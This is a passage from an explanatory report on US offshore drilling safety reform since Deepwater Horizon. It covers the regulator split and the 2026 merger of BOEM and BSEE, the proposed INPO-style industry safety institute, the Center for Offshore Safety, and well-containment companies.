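A limit such as the 1,000-foot rule is prescriptive, meaning that the government decides what is safe and companies comply. North Sea regulators also require a safety case, the kind of document that Shell prepared voluntarily in the United States. To prepare one, the operator and the rig's owner assess the dangers of a specific operation, agree on a plan for managing them, and bring all the contractors into one safety management system. The companies are responsible for finding the dangers, and they usually know more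 about the well than the regulator does.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted to make prescriptive rules at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries and to require safety cases as well. Operators would first prepare safety cases for the riskiest wells, such as those in more than 5,000 feet of water, in complex geology or in the Arctic.

The plug approval shows how a safety-case approach could go wrong. The exception to the 1,000-foot rule already worked like a small safety case, since BP could use its own method if it was equally safe, and the official relied on BP's explanation. A regulator that cannot challenge a company's engineers will approve bad safety cases too. The commission therefore also asked Interior to build its own expertise in assessing risk, and wanted the National Academy of Engineering to help define what makes a well high-risk.

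### What Interior created in 2011

The Interior Department began its own reform before the commission existed. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of MMS on 19 May 2010 and abolished it on 18 June, according to the department's OCS Safety Oversight Board. No major investigation had reported by then. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, links the break-up to public and political attitudes at the time.

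A temporary bureau ran offshore regulation until 2011, when the Interior Department split it in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety. A third office already collected the revenue.

The commission called Salazar's plan a significant improvement, but thought that it did not fully insulate safety work from the pressure to produce more oil and revenue. BSEE matched only part of the commission's design:

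| Feature | Commission's proposal | BSEE |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from leasing | Yes | Yes |
| Legal basis | Its own act of Congress | An order by the Interior Secretary |
| Director | Technical expert, confirmed by the Senate for five to six years | No fixed term or Senate confirmation |
| Funding | Industry fees | Fees and reimbursements covered about two-thirds of costs in 2013 |
| Permits | Power over all drilling and production permits | Issues drilling permits, while BOEM approves exploration plans |
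| Inspections | Scheduled and unannounced | Broadly the same |
| Coast Guard and pipeline duties | Some transferred to the agency | Not transferred |

BSEE had most of the powers the Commission proposed but little of the protection. Because no law required the separation, any later Interior secretary could undo it with another order.

All seven commissioners kept following the reforms after their appointments ended. In Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2012), the first of two report cards, they admitted that the new bureaus were "not completely independent". But they accepted that Interior had strong budgetary and operational reasons for its design, and praised the bureaus' leaders. They also asked Congress to make the split permanent by law. Congress had still not acted a year later, when they repeated the request in Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013).

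### Grades for Congress, the administration and the industry

In 2012, the former commissioners gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). Efstathiou reported in *Panel Report Card* that in 2013 the administration stayed at B, while the industry rose to B- and Congress to D+.

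These grades are a rough guide at best. The former commissioners said that their category grades reflected optimism that work already under way would succeed. Luck also affected the grades, since the commissioners marked the industry down in 2012 because of three recent spills and raised its grade in 2013 partly because there had been no major ones. The environmental group Oceana's *2012 Offshore Drilling Report Card* (2012) was much harsher. It gave government and industry six failing grades and three Ds across the commission's nine groups of recommendations, though Oceana assessed only the measures it thought most useful.

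The plus in Congress's grade was for the RESTORE Act of 2012, which directed 80 percent of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to the Gulf. The commission had recommended that percentage, but for restoring ecosystems. The act also allowed spending on economic development and infrastructure, and the former commissioners feared that these would take a large share.

Congress left the cap on liability unchanged. Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company responsible for an offshore spill owed at most $75 million in damages unless it had been grossly negligent, it had broken a federal safety rule, or one of a few other exceptions applied. BP waived the cap, but a smaller company might have used it or gone bankrupt. The commission argued that such a low limit also gave companies little reason to spend on safety.

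Opponents of a higher liability cap said that insurers would withdraw and small companies would have to leave the Gulf. To address this, the commission suggested phasing in the increase or letting companies pool their insurance, but it did not think a company should be able to cause billions of dollars of damage without paying for it. In April 2013 the cap was still $75 million. The Interior Department later raised it to about $134 million, but only to account for inflation.

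Regulators did more. The original SEMS rule let a company's own employees audit its safety system, although the commission had asked for regular outside audits. In April 2013 BSEE issued a revision that required independent auditors, and it later planned to update the audit requirements again (BSEE, 2025). Interior made less progress on the safety case. In 2012 the former commissioners were pleased that the department was moving towards one, but a year later they were still urging it to develop one.

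### Well-control rules since 2016

The rules on blowout preventers and well control have changed with each administration. BSEE issued the first comprehensive set in 2016, drawing on several investigations of the disaster. In 2019, under President Donald Trump, it revised them to remove what the Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) called "unnecessary regulatory burdens". By then, BSEE had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. Opponents sued, arguing that Interior had not considered how the revision could harm safety.

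In 2023, the Biden administration reversed some of the 2019 changes. The Interior Department said at the time that the 2019 version had weakened certain safety provisions.

After Trump returned to office, an Interior order called for suspending, revising or rescinding the 2023 rule. BSEE's proposal, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), followed in February. In a letter to tribal leaders the next month, BSEE (2026) said the proposal was meant to clarify certain reporting and record-keeping requirements. If that is accurate, the proposal is much narrower than the order allowed.

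### The merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed Order 3451, which merged BOEM and BSEE into a single bureau, the Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Interior had planned the move since the spring. The new bureau's director answers to an assistant secretary and has nine months to decide its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. Revenue collection stays in its separate office.

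The Interior Department wrote in its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed "operational failures by companies and operators, not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS".

The first half of Interior's statement fairly reflects the commission's emphasis on bad management. But the commission named failures in both industry and government as root causes, including ineffective regulatory oversight. The second half contradicts the commission, which wrote that combining different duties in MMS had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" that weakened the agency. The commission also listed an outdated organisational structure among the agency's problems.

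Interior could have made a better argument by criticizing the commission's evidence, since the commission never showed that MMS's structure had caused a particular mistake at Macondo. Instead, Interior cited the reviews as if they supported the merger.

Interior also defined the old conflict of interest narrowly, as the conflict between regulating drilling and collecting revenue. The commission had worried about pressure to increase production as well. That pressure remains, since Interior wrote in the same order that the merger would help it advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

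#### The case for the merger

Interior's main argument for a single bureau is efficiency. The two bureaus had separate executives, computer systems and support staff, although they already shared office locations in New Orleans, California and Alaska. Together they managed nearly 2,000 active leases and nearly 1,300 offshore structures, and carried out about 12,000 inspections a year. Interior expects the single bureau to spend less on overheads and move its experts to where they are needed. At a hearing in May, Burgum said he wanted "more inspectors".

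The Interior Department also says that the safety reforms made since 2010 remain in force. In *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, its page about the change, it promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" during the transition. However, Anchondo (2026) reported in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that, less than a month after the order, Interior proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. The proposal includes changes to the real-time monitoring of blowout preventers. The department said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping Arctic exploration safe.

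Walter Cruickshank, who worked for US offshore regulators for more than 40 years, offers some support for the merger. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that a separate BSEE had given safety officials a regular seat at meetings with the department's leaders. Before the split, safety had come up mostly after accidents. But he thought a merged bureau could give safety the same prominence if its managers wanted to.

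#### The case against it

Cruickshank's condition worries the critics. The commission wanted a safety agency whose position did not depend on what managers wanted. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, called the merger "a reckless gamble" that would bring back the conflicts of interest at MMS. Frances Beinecke, one of the commissioners, was NRDC's president when she served on the commission. The commission's lead investigator has called the plan "exceedingly reckless".

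Critics also doubt that Interior can merge the bureaus, cut their staff and expand their work at the same time. Northey and Stevenson reported in April that the two bureaus had shrunk from 1,500 full-time employees under Biden to about 1,000, and that the administration wanted to reduce that to 874. It also proposed cutting their funding by 42 percent, partly by ending their work on renewable energy. Meanwhile, a 2025 law requires more lease sales in the Gulf and off Alaska, and the new bureau will oversee seabed mining. BSEE's top safety regulator in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left the office "below sustainable levels". The administration put the official on leave after the comment made news.

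Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the merger. They feared the merger would collapse the "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office. GAO had not yet decided whether to take up the request.

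Within a week of the order, the new bureau proposed leasing more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for seabed mining, according to MarineLink's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa* (2026). Its acting director, Matt Giacona, had previously run BOEM, the leasing bureau.

BSEE's record before the merger was mixed, however. GAO auditors found in *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026) that the rules for companies' oil spill response plans still dated from 1997. BSEE had met its target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years, and had carried out fewer preparedness activities since 2019. Its officials cited staff shortages, but also changed priorities and fewer plans to oversee.

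BSEE started updating the 1997 rules soon after it was created in 2011, but in May 2026 its proposal to incorporate the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was stalled within Interior. BSEE was separate from the leasing bureau but still depended on the department, whereas an agency with the independent authority that the commission proposed could have issued its own safety rules.

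## The proposal for an industry safety institute

The commission did not expect even an independent safety agency to make offshore drilling safe by itself. Oil companies pay engineers more than the government can, and they know more about their own wells. In *Lessons Learned*, the third part of *Deep Water*, the commission therefore proposed that the industry also police itself through a private safety institute. It modeled the institute on a body that the nuclear power industry founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

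### Why companies would police each other

The commission appealed to companies' self-interest. After the Macondo blowout, the government halted all deepwater drilling, including on rigs with no connection to BP, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 percent, according to early reports. A careful company could lose money because of a careless one, so it had reason to find out how the others drilled and to press the worst of them to improve.

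The commission also gave examples of voluntary schemes that had failed after government stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks, and it ended the programme four years later, after firms such as Bear Stearns misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities handled toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan instead of federal rules, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission wanted an institute to add to regulation, not replace it.

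### How the nuclear industry does it

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and police its own standards. As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review their findings. INPO discouraged box-ticking, and its inspectors watched how people worked, including in simulator exercises.

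INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO announced only the sites graded 1 at the dinner with other guests.

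The grades also affected insurance costs, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insured utilities' plants against damage on site, charged less for sites with top grades. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

INPO kept its assessments confidential, but it told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO criticized the owner's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

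The oil spill commission told this story to explain how INPO gained its clout. The story is also evidence of how much INPO needed a strong regulator, since peer pressure alone had not been enough.

The commission thought INPO appeared to have made nuclear power safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns of reactors had become much rarer since INPO's early years. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so INPO's effect can't be separated from the regulator's using this trend alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had criticized some inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body could be impartial.

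### What carries over to oil

The oil industry had a similar motive to police itself and plenty of money to do it. The government also had more leverage than in nuclear power. The oil under federal waters belongs to the public, so the government could require companies that drill for it to join an institute.

Drilling rigs would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants, however, which stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. Rigs move between wells with different geology, and the companies range from large multinationals to small independents. Michael Bromwich, who ran Interior's temporary offshore bureau, warned that companies might not want to reveal proprietary technology to one another. Executives would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

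Some of these obstacles are smaller than they look. The nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. There were far more offshore operations than nuclear sites, but the number of exploratory rigs was comparable to the number of nuclear sites, so an institute could begin with the riskiest drilling and add other operations later.

The link to insurance would be harder to copy. Nuclear utilities shared an insurer that could threaten to drop them, but the commission mentioned mutual insurance funds for offshore drilling only as an untested proposal.

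Trout (2025) makes a related argument about AI governance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes an insurance mandate that would encourage the major developers to form a specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual. Trout's comparison is with the nuclear accident, not with Macondo or the commission's institute.

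### The commission's design

The chief executives of leading oil companies would create the institute, and its board would come from the industry's top ranks. The National Commission wanted a director with a record of success in process safety. The institute's own auditors and experts on loan from member companies would assess each member's safety culture, from how it designed wells to how it investigated incidents. Members would have to make their contractors follow the safety rules too.

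Companies would report their audit scores to their boards of directors and their insurers. At annual meetings, the institute would compare members' safety records and give awards to the best. It would also have sanctions, which the commission left to the institute's board to devise. The chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, can expel members in the United States, though the commission cited research suggesting that pressure from the executives of leading firms had mattered more.

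The institute had to be separate from API, the industry's main lobby group. API worked by consensus, which the commission thought made it "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution", and it had a long record of lobbying against stricter rules. The new body could adopt API's standards, but only as part of a search for the best standards worldwide.

After five years, an independent third party would judge whether the institute had improved safety. If it had, the regulator might require every leaseholder and every applicant for a well permit to join.

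The order of these steps weakens the design. Membership would be voluntary for at least five years, and the companies that most needed policing would have the least reason to join. An institute of careful companies might then struggle to prove it had changed anything. The nuclear industry avoided this problem because its insurer expected every utility to belong to INPO.

### The Center for Offshore Safety

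The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, months after the commission's report. *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported that API's board had endorsed the plan. The most detailed independent accounts of the Center come from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, nonprofit institutions that advise the government. Their *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) described the Center as an active forum for improving safety management but "not fully independent of API".

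| Feature | Commission's institute | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to API | None | Part of API's technical side |
| Membership | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Audits | By its own staff and experts on loan from members | By independent firms that the Center accredits |
| Use of results | Scores go to boards and insurers, and members compare records | Members share safety data, and the Center publishes an annual report |
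| Sanctions | Yes, for its board to devise | The 2023 committee described none |
| Outside review | After five years | National Academies studies of offshore safety in 2016 and 2023 |

The Center at first admitted only deepwater operators as full members, but in early 2015 it opened to every company working in federal waters. By May 2016 its members were 14 operators, 6 drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment companies, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. The Gulf alone had about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors at the time (National Academies, *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, 2016).

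The annual fee and the requirement to undergo regular audits and share the results may each have kept some companies out. The Center later cut the fee to a nominal amount, and more small companies joined. By 2023 its members accounted for about 60 percent of production in federal waters.

Reluctance to share data probably does not fully explain the missing 40 percent. By July 2022, companies with 92 percent of production were giving incident data to SafeOCS, a confidential programme funded by BSEE, the government's safety bureau. Some large producers were therefore willing to share data but had not joined the Center.

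The Center accredits the independent auditors who must check the safety management system, or SEMS, of every operator, including those that are not members. This gives an industry body a role backed by government rules, much as the commission wanted. But an audit by an outside firm differs from an INPO inspection, in which managers and engineers from other companies see how a plant runs and their chief executives later hear the grade.

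#### What its data can show

The Center has published members' self-reported incidents since 2013. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) calculates that the companies reporting in 2020 accounted for more than two-thirds of all hours worked in federal waters.

Operators reported 4 incidents in the Center's most serious category in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. Counts this small can vary considerably by chance. The category also combines deaths and multiple injuries with losses of well control, large spills and costly damage, so a lower total does not necessarily mean that blowouts have become less likely.

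A more useful figure is the share of planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing that companies completed. Operators averaged 89.2 percent in 2021, but individual companies ranged from 72.4 to 100 percent. An institute like the one the commission proposed would have pressed the company with the lowest rate to explain it to its peers.

BSEE's figures do not show whether major accidents have become less likely either. Companies reported nine losses of well control in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021. Although there were fewer in 2021 than in 2013, the rate per hour worked on drilling and well operations was almost twice as high. The committee called BSEE's process-safety trends inconclusive.

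### Assessments and the industry's reply

In 2016 a National Academies committee told the industry to carry out the commission's proposal for an independent body with no advocacy role. The Center could become that body if it left API. The committee also wanted to go further than the commission by making membership one test of whether an operator or contractor was fit to work offshore. It left open whether the government or the industry would enforce this.

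The committee praised the Center's work but objected to its tie with API, largely because it thought the public would distrust a safety body housed in an organisation known for promoting its members' interests.

Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied in an Oil & Gas Journal interview, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016). He said that the Center had identified the same areas for improvement soon after Macondo and was already working on them. Its documents were free online, and "essentially, every SEMS audit" had used its tools, so companies could benefit without joining. This is a reasonable defence of the Center as a source of guidance, but it does not answer the case for compulsory membership, because a company that can take the guidance without joining can also ignore it. In the published interview, Williams did not address the proposal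 to leave API.

By 2023 the National Academies had become more sympathetic to the arrangement. Their new committee noted that API organized the Center separately from its lobbying, and that using API's administration let the Center spend its money on safety. Williams, a member of the committee, had retired from the Center in 2020 but still consulted for it. The National Academies declared this a conflict of interest, but said the committee needed someone with current experience of the industry's own safety reforms.

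The separation from lobbying has limits. Offshore Engineer's *API Names Upstream Policy VP* reported that API announced Williams's successor, Russell Holmes, together with its own new vice president for upstream policy.

In the National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023), the committee credited the Center and other reforms with reducing risk, but found no apparent industry-wide effort to strengthen safety culture. Some companies had worked on theirs for years, while many others were doing little or nothing. This is close to the problem the commission had wanted the institute to solve.

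The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has been more positive. In 2014 it asked API to publish a standard for managing the equipment and procedures that prevent major accidents. In June 2025 the board voted to close the recommendation because API had taken an acceptable alternative course. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) cites API's revised standard for safety management systems and the work of the Center, which it describes as highly valuable.

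The vote supports the Center less than it appears to, because the board was judging API's response to one technical recommendation and did not consider whether the Center should be independent or its membership compulsory. Two years earlier, the National Academies had found the revised standard vague about human factors, or how people and equipment work together. BSEE had not yet made the new version mandatory.

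### Containing the next blowout

The industry moved fastest on containment. In July 2010, six months before the commission reported, four of the five largest oil companies created the nonprofit Marine Well Containment Company and committed an initial $1 billion. They planned equipment that could mobilize within 24 hours and, within weeks, collect up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day from a well in 10,000 feet of water. Any operator in the Gulf could join or buy access.

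Helix Energy Solutions, a contractor that had helped contain the Macondo spill, offered a smaller and cheaper system based on the equipment it had used there. Many independent producers preferred it because they worried about the cost of the larger one.

Containment was probably easier to agree on than an institute because a company could pay for shared equipment without letting competitors inspect its rigs. But better containment could have shortened the spill, not prevented the explosion.

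The commission welcomed both systems but thought their designers had focused on a repeat of Macondo. Neither system could have dealt with an accident like the 1979 Ixtoc blowout off Mexico, in which the rig collapsed on top of the well. The commission also feared that the funding would not last. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the industry had promised to fund research through another nonprofit, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, but let the commitment lapse as memories faded. To prevent this from happening again, the commission suggested an independent advisory board with members from industry, government and environmental groups.

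Both systems still existed in 2023. The Helix system had become an independent nonprofit, now called HWCG, and the National Academies credited both organisations with improving capping technology, spill plans and drills.
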